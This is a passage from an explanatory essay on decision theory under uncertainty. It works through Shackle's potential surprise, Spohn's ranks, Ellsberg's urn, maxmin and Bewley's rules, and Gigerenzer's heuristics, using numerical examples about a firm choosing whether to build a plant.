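The cruder method may be safer. Suppose a loss of £1 million would bankrupt the firm. Under the cruder method, the director will reject the plant that might explode if she takes losses seriously up to a surprise of 9. Under the refined method, the explosion becomes a standardized loss of only £200,000, which looks affordable. She could avoid this by using an ascendancy function that rises much more steeply for ruinous losses, but she would have to know to do so. Shackle does not claim that the refined method is more practical.

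### The same plant by expected value

To calculate an expected value for the plant, we need probabilities. Suppose the gains of 100, 300 and 600 have probabilities of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.03, and the losses of 50, 200 and 500 have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.02. The expected value is

35 + 45 + 18 − 15 − 30 − 10 = 43,

or £43,000. All six outcomes contribute to this figure, and the largest contributions come from the gains of 300 and 100.

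If the explosion has a probability of 1% and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected value falls to about £23,000. At 3% it is about −£18,000. The firm breaks even at about 2.1%, so its decision may depend on whether the chance of an explosion is 1% or 3%, and it has no record it could use to find out.

Shackle's method has a similar weakness. At a surprise of 9, the explosion is the focus loss. Above 9.4, the focus loss goes back to the ordinary −200; at 9.5, for example, the explosion's ascendancy is only 100. Probably no one can tell a surprise of 9 from one of 9.5 more reliably than a chance of 1% from one of 3%. With potential surprise, the director's figures don't have to add up, but her choice can still depend on a figure that she can only guess.

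The case for looking at extremes is easier to see in a pandemic. Derbyshire criticises the British government for modelling the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020 before imposing a strict quarantine. The models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and some authors blame them for a two-week delay. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and sees the delay as an example of thinking in expected values.

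However, a careful expected-value calculation would also have favoured acting quickly. Suppose cases double either every three days or every six, and both are equally likely. After 30 days, they will have multiplied by either 1,024 or 32, an average of 528. A planner who assumes a doubling time of 4.5 days, halfway between the two, gets only about 100. The planner's mistake is to put a single best guess into the model, whereas averaging the outcomes across the possible growth rates already gives the bad case a great deal of weight.

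### Discarding all but two outcomes

Suppose a second plant has a smallest gain of 140 instead of the first plant's 100, and a smallest loss of 10 instead of 50. Its middle gain is 299 instead of 300, and everything else is the same. With the probabilities above, its expected value is about £69,000 instead of £43,000. But its focus gain is 299, with an ascendancy of 149.5, and its focus loss is still 200, so a director who follows Shackle will prefer the first plant.

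Shackle's defence is that only one of the outcomes can come true. He asks why anyone should give weight to any gain but the best when several seem equally possible. He thinks counting the others makes sense only in a long series of trials. This is not convincing, because the smallest gain may well be the one that comes true, and then the firm will benefit from the extra £40,000 even if it builds only one plant.

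Stephen responds to several criticisms of Shackle's approach while trying to preserve its spirit. He also compares it with expected utility as a way to make sense of the legal standard of negligence in England and the United States. Negligence is an interesting case because a court has to judge how much care someone took over an accident that happened once. In expected-utility terms, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In Shackle's terms, we would ask whether the accident was serious and believable enough that it should have held the person's attention. That is fairly close to how people talk about foreseeable harm, though it leaves open how much the person should have spent to prevent it.

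Another response is to keep Shackle's complaint about additivity and drop his focus outcomes. Basili and Zappia (2003), in *Probabilistic versus non-probabilistic decision making*, find that his formal measure resembles the "non-additive" probabilities of later decision theory, which do not have to add up to 1. Basili and Zappia (2009), in *Shackle and Modern Decision Theory*, argue that this later work, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, confirms that Shackle was right to oppose reliance on exact probabilities. Their decision rule, Choquet expected utility, takes account of all the outcomes, so it avoids the problem with the two plants. This vindicates much of Shackle's criticism but not his theory of choice, to which it is an alternative.

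### Many routes to the same loss

Suppose a plant has 20 parts, and the failure of any one would shut it down. If each failure has a surprise of 6, a shutdown also has a surprise of 6, just as it would if the plant had only one such part. But if each part has an independent 5% chance of failing, the probability of a shutdown is 5% with one part and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, with 20.

Shackle writes that extra routes to an outcome matter only if the decision-maker supposes they make it more possible. This exception would let the director give the 20-part plant a lower surprise, but it contradicts the formula, which allows only the minimum. He adds that if one route is already perfectly possible, more routes cannot make the outcome more possible. That is true, but they can still make it much more likely.

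A raffle with 1,000 tickets illustrates the same point. One ticket must win, so at least one must have a surprise of 0. If the tickets are all alike, they must all have a surprise of 0. A woman with one ticket must therefore find winning and losing both perfectly possible, and her surprise figures would be the same if she had 999 tickets. *Shackle's Ultra-Subjective Approach to the Decision-Making Problem under Uncertainty* (Fontini, 2010) also concludes that potential surprise can handle only a limited type of uncertainty.

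### A private scale

One director may rate as 5 the same degree of surprise that another rates as 7. This doesn't matter when a person decides alone. If she relabels every 5 on her scale as a 7, she can adjust her ascendancy function to match, and the same outcomes will hold her attention, because her attention depends on which combinations of size and surprise she finds equally arresting. The difference becomes a problem when a board has to combine several directors' judgments, or when an outsider wants to know whether a judgment was any good.

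Hsia proposes a way to calibrate the scale. Suppose a machine holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls, and 21,000 draws with replacement have produced 10,424 black balls and 10,576 white ones. You then learn the true ratio. A ratio of 1 to 1 rates 0 for surprise, and a billion to 1 rates 10. You rate the ratios in between by how surprised you feel, without calculating. You can then rate other events by comparison. If you gave a ratio of 51 to 43 a 4, and a bird that cannot fly would surprise you just as much, the bird also gets a 4.

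This gives one person a common scale for birds, balls and factories. Two people's scales may still differ, and Hsia accepts that the results are subjective. The example also shows how far a feeling of surprise can differ from the evidence. With a ratio of 51 to 43, a result as even as the one observed would be more than ten standard deviations from the average. By that standard, a surprise of 4 is much too low. Hsia deliberately measures how surprised people are, but a firm choosing a plant needs to know how surprised it ought to be.

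### Testing the theory

In *The Possibility of Possibility*, Hey (1985) wrote that controversy had raged over the relevance of Shackle's ideas since his 1949 book. Ford and Ghose later tested Shackle's theory in an experiment (*Shackle's Theory of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, 1995), then examined whether possibility, potential surprise, probability or belief is the basic form of people's uncertainty (*The Primitive Uncertainty Construct*, 1998).

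Shackle's theory is hard to refute with a single choice. Each person has her own surprise curve and ascendancy function, so an experimenter can explain almost any choice afterwards by adjusting them. But for any curve and function, the theory predicts that only one gain and one loss can matter at a time, apart from ties. An experimenter could test this by offering to improve a project's outcomes slightly, one at a time. If a person would pay for a small improvement in each of three different gains, she isn't choosing by a single focus gain.

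In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) tested the effect of question wording. Participants in a simulated planning exercise gave values for extreme outcomes under three expressions of uncertainty, including "probable". Derbyshire concludes that his adapted method helps risk assessors expect surprises. This finding supports asking people about extremes in Shackle's way, but Derbyshire did not test whether people then choose between projects based on the projects' focus outcomes.

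### Surprise as a theory of belief

One can use Shackle's measure of belief without accepting his theory of choice. In *Potential surprise*, the American philosopher Isaac Levi (1984) reconstructs the measure using an approach he first took in 1966. He evaluates Shackle's decision theory from the perspective of a theory he prefers, and compares the measure with those philosophers had proposed for how well evidence supports a hypothesis. He concludes that philosophers should take Shackle's ideas seriously, but that their most interesting use is not the one Shackle intended.

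Surprise can be useful in inference, where the aim is to decide what to believe. It can even come from probabilities. Suppose three rival hypotheses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which average 1/3. An inquirer rejects any hypothesis whose probability is below some fraction of that average, and a bolder inquirer uses a larger fraction, up to 1. Anyone whose fraction is above 0.3 rejects the third hypothesis. Only someone using a fraction above 0.9 also rejects the second, and nobody rejects the first.

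A hypothesis counts as more surprising if even a cautious inquirer would reject it. Subtracting the fractions from 1 and multiplying by 10 gives the three hypotheses degrees of surprise of 0, 1 and 7. To reject "the second or the third", an inquirer must be bold enough to reject both, so the combined hypothesis has a surprise of 1, the lower of the two. These figures obey Shackle's rules, so a person can have both probabilities and degrees of surprise and use them for different purposes.

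Mathematicians and computer scientists have developed similar measures. Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, gives each event a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. *Belief revision and incongruity* (2023), a paper on how people understand jokes, credits Shackle with the first version of the theory and states the connection as

surprise(A) = 1 − possibility(A).

The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, which is Shackle's minimum rule turned upside down.

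In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn grades disbelief with whole numbers, now called *ranks*. A rank of 0 means no disbelief, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. Ranks follow the same rules for "not" and "or" as Shackle's measure, but they have no maximum. Spohn objects to a maximum because a person who reaches it can never change her mind, the same problem that a probability of 0 creates. He also notes that Glenn Shafer had shown Shackle's measure to be a special case of *belief functions*, the more general measure that Hsia uses.

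Spohn's main complaint is that Shackle never explained how surprise should change when a person learns something. Shackle's formula for "A and B" uses the surprise of B given A, but he left that quantity undefined. Spohn defines the rank of B given A as

rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A).

Suppose the director has these ranks:

| | Machines stay sound | Machines corrode |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 0 | 4 |
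| Weak demand | 1 | 3 |

She believes that demand will be strong and that the machines will stay sound, since that is the only combination she does not disbelieve. If the machines did corrode, she would expect customers to lose patience and demand to be weak. She now learns that they are corroding. The rank of corrosion was 3, the lower figure in its column, so she subtracts 3 from both figures and gets 1 for strong demand and 0 for weak. How far she raises the other column depends on how much she trusts the news. If she raises it by 2, the table becomes:

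| | Machines stay sound | Machines corrode |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 2 | 1 |
| Weak demand | 3 | 0 |

She now believes that the machines will corrode and that demand will be weak. If later inspections show that the first report was wrong, she can revise the figures by the same method.

Spohn also explains that ranks behave like orders of magnitude of probability. Suppose rank 1 means a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and rank 2 about 1 in a million. Twenty events of rank 2 then have a combined probability of about 20 in a million, which is still closer to rank 2 than to rank 1. The minimum rule is therefore a good approximation if the steps on the scale are very large and the routes are few. It fails for the plant with 20 parts because 5% and 64% are the same order of magnitude on such a scale, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to build the plant.

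In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn traces his own ranking theory back to potential surprise and says that Knightian uncertainty is "just uncertainty", not a special kind. Ranks may be easier to get from experts, who can give their judgments in coarser terms, and they are simpler to compute with. But Spohn still sees a place for probability, because frequencies are so closely tied to probabilities that he sees no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks. An insurer would lose most of the information in a table of house fires by converting it into ranks.

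## Using a set of probabilities instead of one

A director who finds ranks too coarse and a single probability too precise can give a range of probabilities. She might put the chance that the new plant succeeds between 0.3 and 0.6, without choosing a number within that range.

### Probabilities without numbers

In 1921 Keynes denied that every probability has a number. According to Gerrard, he allowed that a probability may have a number, may lack one but still be comparable with others, may not be comparable, or may be unknown. Suppose the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes saw no reason why rain must then be more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not, and he thought a walker might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

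Keynes also discussed a 1911 court case about a newspaper beauty contest. The newspaper received 6,000 photographs, readers voted for 50 finalists, and one man was to pick 12 winners. A finalist who had not been given a fair opportunity to meet him sued for the value of her lost chance of winning, and one of the appeal judges put that chance at about 12 in 50. Keynes called this rough justice because it ignored some of the evidence. She had come top in her district, which improved her chances by an amount nobody could state, and the result also depended on the man's taste.

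Keynes noticed that people often place a probability between two numbers and then assume that it must be one particular number in between. Later theorists dropped that assumption and used the whole range.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random and win £90 if you bet correctly on its colour. Would you rather bet on red or on black? For the same prize, would you rather bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow"?

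Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, devised this problem (with a $100 prize) to test Savage's axioms. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961), he reports that people very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the bets whose odds they know.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If the person wants the best chance of winning £90, her choices imply

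P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. How much she values £90 makes no difference, because every bet pays either £90 or nothing. Her choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that outcome should not affect her choice.

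Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and he mentions a minority with the opposite preferences. But he found that many thoughtful people kept their choices after he explained that they conflicted with Savage's axioms. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. This matters because Savage offered the axioms as rules people would want to obey on reflection.

### Judging a bet by its lowest expected value

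In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986), the proposed explanation is that people have too little information to settle on one *prior*, meaning a probability distribution they hold before further evidence arrives. They therefore consider a set of priors, work out an act's expected utility under each, and judge the act by the lowest result. If C is the set and *u* is utility, then

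value of an act = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of *u* under P.

This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*, because the person picks the act with the largest minimum. Taking utility as equal to money, here are the four bets when the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60:

| Bet | Expected value, 0 black | Expected value, 30 black | Expected value, 60 black | Lowest |
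|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Black | £0 | £30 | £60 | £0 |
| Black or yellow | £60 | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| Red or yellow | £90 | £60 | £30 | £30 |

The rule ranks bets by their worst expected value, so it ranks red above black (30 to 0) and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow" (60 to 30), which is the usual pattern. Someone who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent between the four bets, because any of them could pay nothing.

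Gilboa and Schmeidler keep Savage's requirement that a person can compare any two acts, but they weaken the independence requirement, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under full independence, if a woman prefers bet A to bet B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and any third bet C to a coin toss between B and C. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when C gives the same result whatever happens.

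They make the change to allow for hedging. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth £0 under maxmin. If a fair coin decides after the draw which of the two bets counts, any ball that isn't red gives a half chance of £90. The expected value is therefore £30 however many black balls there are. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that people like such a mixture of two equally good acts at least as much as either act alone. They prove that anyone who satisfies their axioms acts as though she had a set of priors and used the maxmin rule.

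The set reflects her preferences, so it need not include every physically possible mixture. If she considers only mixtures with 15 to 45 black balls, the bet on black is worth £15 to her and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth £45. She still makes Ellsberg's choices, but would give up less to avoid the unknown odds.

### Weighing the best case too

Someone who dislikes looking only at the worst case can use *alpha-maxmin*, which includes the best case as well:

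value = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility.

If α is 1, this is maxmin, and if α is 0, the person looks only at the best case. With α at 3/4 and the full range of 0 to 60 black balls, the bet on black is worth 1/4 × 60 = £15, and "red or yellow" is worth 3/4 × 30 + 1/4 × 90 = £45.

Ellsberg proposed valuing a bet at a weighted average of its lowest expected value and its expected value under the person's best estimate, with more weight on the estimate the more confident she is in it. If her best estimate is 30 black balls and she weights the two equally, the same bets are again worth £15 and £45. An observer therefore cannot tell from these choices whether she has a narrow range and is very cautious within it, or has a wide range and is less cautious.

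*Choquet expected utility* gives each event a weight *v* from 0 to 1. Like Shackle's degrees of potential surprise, these weights need not add up as probabilities do, but an event that includes another must weigh at least as much. In Ellsberg's urn, we can set each weight to the event's lowest possible probability. Red then gets 1/3, black and yellow get 0 each, and "black or yellow" gets 2/3.

To value an act, one starts with the payoff it guarantees and adds each further step up, multiplied by the weight of getting at least that much. Suppose a ticket pays £90 for red, £60 for black and £30 for yellow. It guarantees £30. It pays at least £60 on "red or black", which has a weight of 1/3, and £90 on red, which also has a weight of 1/3. Its value is

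30 + 30 × 1/3 + 30 × 1/3 = £50.

Maxmin gives the same answer, because the worst case is an urn with no black balls, where the ticket has an expected value of £50. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the two theories agree when the weights are convex, meaning *v*(A or B) + *v*(A and B) ≥ *v*(A) + *v*(B), and the set contains every prior that gives each event at least its weight. Otherwise they can differ. Choquet weights can also describe people who like ambiguity, for example by giving black and yellow weights of 0.4 each.

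### Staying put unless every prior agrees

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Truman Bewley drops the requirement that a person can compare any two acts. He also assumes inertia, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley 2011), this means she makes a change only if it raises her expected payoff under every distribution in her set.

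The plant costs £10 million and brings in £25 million if it works. If the chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected result of building it ranges from a loss of £2.5 million to a gain of £5 million, so the firm does not build. If success would bring in £35 million, the expected gain is at least £0.5 million, so the firm builds.

Now suppose the firm has already committed to the £25 million plant but can cancel for free. Cancelling would also be better under some priors and worse under others, so the firm goes ahead. The directors' beliefs and the money at stake are the same as before, but doing nothing now means building the plant. Under maxmin, they would reject the plant in both cases, because its lowest expected value is negative.

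Bewley's rule gives a formal basis for the behaviour of the man who would buy a rain ticket at £0.40 and sell it at £0.60, but do neither at £0.50. It also fits people who still can't choose between two options after a small bonus is added to one. It explains Ellsberg's choices less well. Swapping a bet on red for a bet on black changes the expected value by between −£30 and +£30, so a person with either ticket keeps it. If she has neither, the rule does not favour red. Bewley also has to explain why it is rational to keep the status quo when it arose by accident. According to a review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), defending inertia is a central problem of the paper.

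### Do people choose as if they had several priors?

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested these theories on data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices, dividing a budget among three assets whose prices changed each round. Each asset paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, while the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. Someone who disliked ambiguity could buy equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, so that the payout would be the same in either of those two states.

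The researchers gave each person a consistency score between 0 and 1 for each theory. Suppose a woman spends 100 on portfolio A when B would have cost 97. In another round, she spends 100 on B when A would have cost 92. These choices conflict, because each suggests that she prefers the portfolio she bought. If we shrink both budgets by just over 3%, she can no longer afford B in the first round and the conflict disappears, so her score for basic consistency is 0.97. Her score for expected utility is lower if the budgets have to shrink further before some expected-utility maximiser could have made all her choices.

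| Theory | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| One prior, without the expected-utility formula | 44.8% |
| The better of the last two for each person | 50.0% |
| Upper bound for multiple-prior models | 68.2% |

Only some of the improvement from 28.6% to 50.0% can count as evidence for sets of probabilities, because one of the two models that produce it uses a single prior. Alpha-maxmin was the better explanation for 42.9% of people, the single-prior model was better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest. The 68.2% is the upper limit for any multiple-prior model that treats the two uncertain states alike and avoids plainly inferior portfolios, but no specific model has been shown to reach it.

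Allowing several priors can never worsen the fit, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who followed the single-prior theory with random errors. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real people responded to ambiguity. One man, for example, almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. He scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under alpha-maxmin.

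The typical response was mild. Alpha-maxmin fitted best with α slightly above 1/2 and worst with α near 0 or 1. At exactly 1/2, it is the same as expected utility. This counts against the idea that people consider every possible mixture and then assume the worst, but it does not rule out maxmin with a narrow set. In Ellsberg's urn, maxmin with 27 to 33 black balls gives the same values as an α of 0.55 over the full range.

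Ambiguity also explains only some of the departures from Savage's expected utility theory. In a companion experiment, 168 people made the same kind of choices with all three probabilities known, and their choices fit expected utility about as poorly.

### When news changes the plan

Suppose a woman who follows maxmin chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Someone then looks at the ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. If there are *b* black balls, the probability of black is now *b*/(30 + *b*), which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red is 30/(30 + *b*), which can be anything from 1/3 to 1. The lowest expected value of her bet is now £0, compared with £30 for the bet she turned down.

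She would therefore pay £5 to swap, but she could have chosen "red or yellow" for nothing at the start. Compared with that choice, her two decisions leave her £5 worse off if the ball is red or black, and no better off if it is yellow, because both bets win on yellow. This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility with one prior and revises it by Bayes's rule.

A defender of maxmin can reply that the bettor should anticipate this. If she can bind herself to keep "black or yellow", her expected winnings are £60 whatever the mixture. If she can't, she should realise that she will pay to swap, which makes the bet worth only £25 to her. She should then take "red or yellow" at the start, which is worth £30 to her. She wastes no money this way, but gives up the bet she liked best. The reply works, but it makes her depend on being able to bind herself, which a person with one prior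 doesn't need to do.

### When news widens the range

Before the news, the probability of red was exactly 1/3. Afterwards, it was anywhere from 1/3 to 1, so learning something widened her range. In a worse case, a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from another urn, which contains only black and yellow balls in unknown proportion. The woman has a bet that pays £90 if the coin lands heads. The bet is worth £45, and she can sell it for £20. The friend then tells her whether the results "match", meaning heads with black or tails with yellow.

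If the share of black balls is *q*, the probability of heads is *q* after a match and 1 − *q* after a mismatch. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, her probability of heads changes from 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1 whichever answer she hears. Her bet is now worth £0 under maxmin, and she sells it for £20. She knew in advance that this would happen whatever the friend told her, so she would have paid not to hear the answer, even though it was free.

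If she knew that 90% of the balls were black, a match would be strong evidence of heads. Her ignorance about the urn therefore now matters to a bet on the coin, so the wider range is not absurd in itself. Her mistake is to sell the bet. If she had decided beforehand to keep it whatever she heard, that plan would have been worth £45 for every value of *q*.

In ordinary statistical work, more data usually narrows the range. Bewley shows that in a standard regression model, a suitable set of priors produces a set of estimates with the same properties as a standard confidence region. New information therefore causes the least trouble for an analyst collecting similar cases, or for a firm that can decide once and stick to its decision, and more trouble for a firm that takes years to build a plant and reconsiders at every stage.

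### Too much caution?

Suppose the directors think the plant's chance of success is between 0.35 and 0.80. The £25 million plant breaks even at 0.40, so building it has an expected profit across nearly the whole range. Under maxmin they would still reject it, because at 0.35 it has an expected loss of £1.25 million. If the bottom of the range were 0.41, they would build. Their decision therefore depends on the exact lower limit, even though they used a range to avoid having to give a precise probability.

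Ellsberg thought the lower limit might be easier to judge than the best guess. A person's best guess might change almost hourly with his mood, but he could be fairly sure of the worst expectation that was still reasonable. Ellsberg also agreed that considering only the worst case ignores evidence. Under his blended rule, with a best estimate of 0.6 and equal weights, the plant is worth half of £5 million minus half of £1.25 million, or about £1.9 million, so the directors build it.

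Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. He replied that the estimate may rest on very little information, and that when the stakes are high it makes sense to prefer acts whose expected value doesn't depend much on it, as long as their expected value under that estimate isn't too much lower. This is a reasonable defence of some caution, but it leaves open how much expected value to give up.

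A cautious rule can also be dangerous. Suppose an old furnace has a known 5% chance of a serious accident each year. The best estimate for a new one is 2%, but the true chance could be as high as 8%. Under maxmin, the firm keeps the old furnace. Ellsberg recognised this bias towards familiar methods, even risky ones, and added that confidence in the familiar risks may be mistaken.

### Are these models Knightian?

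Economists often use "Knightian" for uncertainty described by a set of probabilities. Bewley put Knight's name in his title, and Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, write of "the Knightian distinction between risk and ambiguity". *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, a post about work with the economist Roman Frydman, instead applies the term to uncertainty that comes from unforeseeable structural change.

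Ellsberg's urns are an odd illustration of Knight's idea. Ellsberg came across Knight's own urn example only after he had begun collecting answers, and he pointed out that those answers contradicted Knight's view of how a person would have to bet on it. Gerrard adds that the proportions in an urn are unknown but knowable, and that Knight treated this as mere ignorance. Nobody can learn the odds for a new factory by checking, as they could with an urn.

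All of these models also assume a complete list of states. Gerrard describes a classification by Packard, Clark and Klein that groups ambiguity with risk for this reason, and reserves the other kinds of uncertainty for cases where the list of options or outcomes is open. A director could include "anything else" in her list and give it a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. She would not need an exact probability, but she would still have to put a value on "anything else".

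Models that use a set of probabilities still need a list of possible outcomes, which is a stronger objection from Shackle's point of view than from Knight's. Knight's manufacturer can list the outcomes but has no similar cases to count, and a set of priors describes that situation fairly well. Ellsberg's blended rule comes closest to Knight, who wrote that action depends on a person's confidence in his opinion as well as on how favourable the opinion is. The name "Knightian uncertainty" is therefore fair when the odds are missing, but misleading if readers take it to include outcomes nobody has thought of.

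## Gigerenzer: simple rules for an uncertain world

A director who gives a range of probabilities still needs a list of outcomes to attach them to. Gigerenzer thinks nobody can complete such a list for most important decisions. In those cases, he advises people to stop looking for the best option and use a *heuristic*, a decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information.

Knight left a gap for a theory of this kind. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017) point out in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* that he never tried to work out systematically how people decide under uncertainty. He did remark that people make ordinary decisions on crude estimates, without trying to consider everything that matters. In *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, Rakow (2010) compares this remark to the later work of Herbert Simon, Gigerenzer's main inspiration.

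### What Gigerenzer means by uncertainty

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, distinguishes decisions by what people know about the outcomes:

| Situation | Complete list of outcomes | Known probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Roulette |
| Ambiguity | Yes | No | A slot machine with an undisclosed bias |
| Uncertainty | No | No | Planning a war |

He adds *intractable* problems, which are well defined but too large for anyone to solve. A salesman who must visit *n* towns and return home has (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. That is 12 routes for 5 towns and 181,440 for 10, and for 61 towns it is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. (Chess is a better example, because mathematicians have found the shortest routes through thousands of towns without checking every route.)

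His definitions have changed. In 2017, Mousavi and Gigerenzer called a situation uncertain if the options, the consequences or the probabilities were unknown. Ellsberg's urn is uncertain by that definition but only ambiguous by the 2024 one. They also said that uncertainty comes in many shades, the mildest being *out-of-sample prediction*, or predicting cases not used to build the rule. Someone who predicts which of two cities is larger knows both possible answers, so success at this task does not show that a rule works under uncertainty in the 2024 sense.

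Knight separated risk from uncertainty differently. He counted fire insurance as a risk because insurers have records of fires, even though they can't foresee every way a house might burn. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive processes in decisions under risk*, attribute to Knight the view that risk means perfect knowledge, which fits a roulette wheel but not fire insurance. Mousavi and Gigerenzer describe his view more accurately, including mortality tables as well as dice in what he counted as risk.

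Gigerenzer also says that Friedman misread Knight by reducing uncertainty to missing probabilities. But Knight was mostly worried about missing probabilities, since the manufacturer in his example can easily list the possible outcomes. Gigerenzer's current definition of uncertainty is closer to Shackle's complaint that lists of possible outcomes are incomplete.

Gigerenzer claims more than he needs to when he says that under uncertainty nobody can meaningfully construct even a subjective probability distribution. A director can still assign a probability of 0.6 to "the plant pays off", and that number is meaningful even if she finds it hard to justify.

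### From Simon to ecological rationality

Simon, an American economist and psychologist, asked how people reason when they lack the complete information and unlimited powers of calculation that standard economic theory assumes they have. He called his approach *bounded rationality*. One of its rules is satisficing. As Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) describe it in *Heuristics*, a person sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A woman looking for a flat might take the first one she sees with two bedrooms for under £1,200 a month. She doesn't need to know how many flats there are or how likely the next one is to be better.

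Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. The woman's rule works well if suitable flats are common, but if there are none at her price, she will search forever unless she lowers her standard. So we can't judge the rule without knowing about the town.

Gigerenzer says that some economists took over Simon's term "bounded rationality" to mean finding the best option after allowing for the cost of searching, while some psychologists used it to mean irrationality. He therefore adopted the name *ecological rationality* for the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which someone uses it. He also extended Simon's work from preferences, such as which flat the woman should prefer, to inferences, such as which of two cities is larger. Unlike preferences, these inferences have a correct answer, so researchers can count how often a rule gets it right.

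### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also studied heuristics, but mainly for the errors they cause. In their best-known problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. By additivity,

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist),

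so "bank teller" must be at least as probable.

Gigerenzer replies that "probable" can mean "plausible" when people apply it to a single person. If an experimenter instead asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and feminists, the error largely disappears, which is good evidence that people understand the rule. But the original answer is still wrong in some settings. Linda's friends would be foolish to back the longer description if someone offered them £100 for correctly backing one of the two.

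His other main complaint is that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics are too vague to test. Neth and Gigerenzer give the example of "representativeness", the tendency to judge probability by resemblance. Psychologists have used it to explain why gamblers expect black after a run of reds, and also why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again. Since representativeness can explain either expectation after the fact, it does not predict which one people will have.

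The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. Guala, a philosopher at the University of Milan, says that expected utility theory gave Kahneman and Tversky a benchmark for measuring mistakes. Gigerenzer says that they embraced it as a norm. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Why Kahneman matters*, more cautiously say that Kahneman did not think the axioms necessarily tell people what to do. A psychologist can measure how far people depart from a rule without believing that they should always follow it, but calling the departures "biases" makes it hard to separate the measurement from that belief.

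Gigerenzer would rather judge people by how well they do in the world than by how consistent they are. With Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, he looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They found more than 100 studies in which people had circular preferences, but none that showed anyone losing money through repeated trades that exploited those preferences. This weakens the practical force of the Dutch book argument. Inconsistency may still do harm, since a person may lose by choosing badly even if nobody sets out to exploit her, and psychologists will not see that loss if they only study people in the laboratory.

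Kahneman seldom answered Gigerenzer in print. Collins, in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*, found only one substantive reply in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a note at the back. In it, Kahneman calls the evidence that people use Gigerenzer's rules "thin and contested", and defends the mind's ability to process a lot of information quickly. Even if he is right about the evidence, the rules could still be good ones, because whether people use a rule is a separate question from whether they should.

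### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's rules are specific enough to run on a computer. Most have a search rule for what to look at, a stopping rule for when to stop looking, and a decision rule for how to choose. A person using *take-the-best* infers which of two options scores higher on something they can't yet observe.

Suppose a firm wants to know which of two sites for a shop will sell more. It has records of its existing shops, and a few yes-or-no facts, or *cues*, about each site. The *validity* of a cue is how often it points to the better seller when two shops differ on it:

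validity = right inferences / (right + wrong inferences).

If the firm compares 50 pairs of shops in which only one is near a station, and that one sells more in 40 of them, the validity is 0.80. Here are three invented sites:

| Cue | Validity | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a station | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| On the main street | 0.70 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has parking | 0.65 | No | Yes | Yes |
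| No rival nearby | 0.60 | No | Yes | Yes |

The firm then follows these steps:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two sites differ.
3. Choose the site with the "yes". If no cue separates them, guess.

To compare A with B, the firm looks at the station cue, which is the same for both, and then at the main street cue, which favours A. It never looks at parking or rivals. To compare A with C, it needs only the station cue, which also favours A. A firm that used *tallying*, which counts the cues in a site's favour without weighting them, would prefer both B and C to A, by three cues to two.

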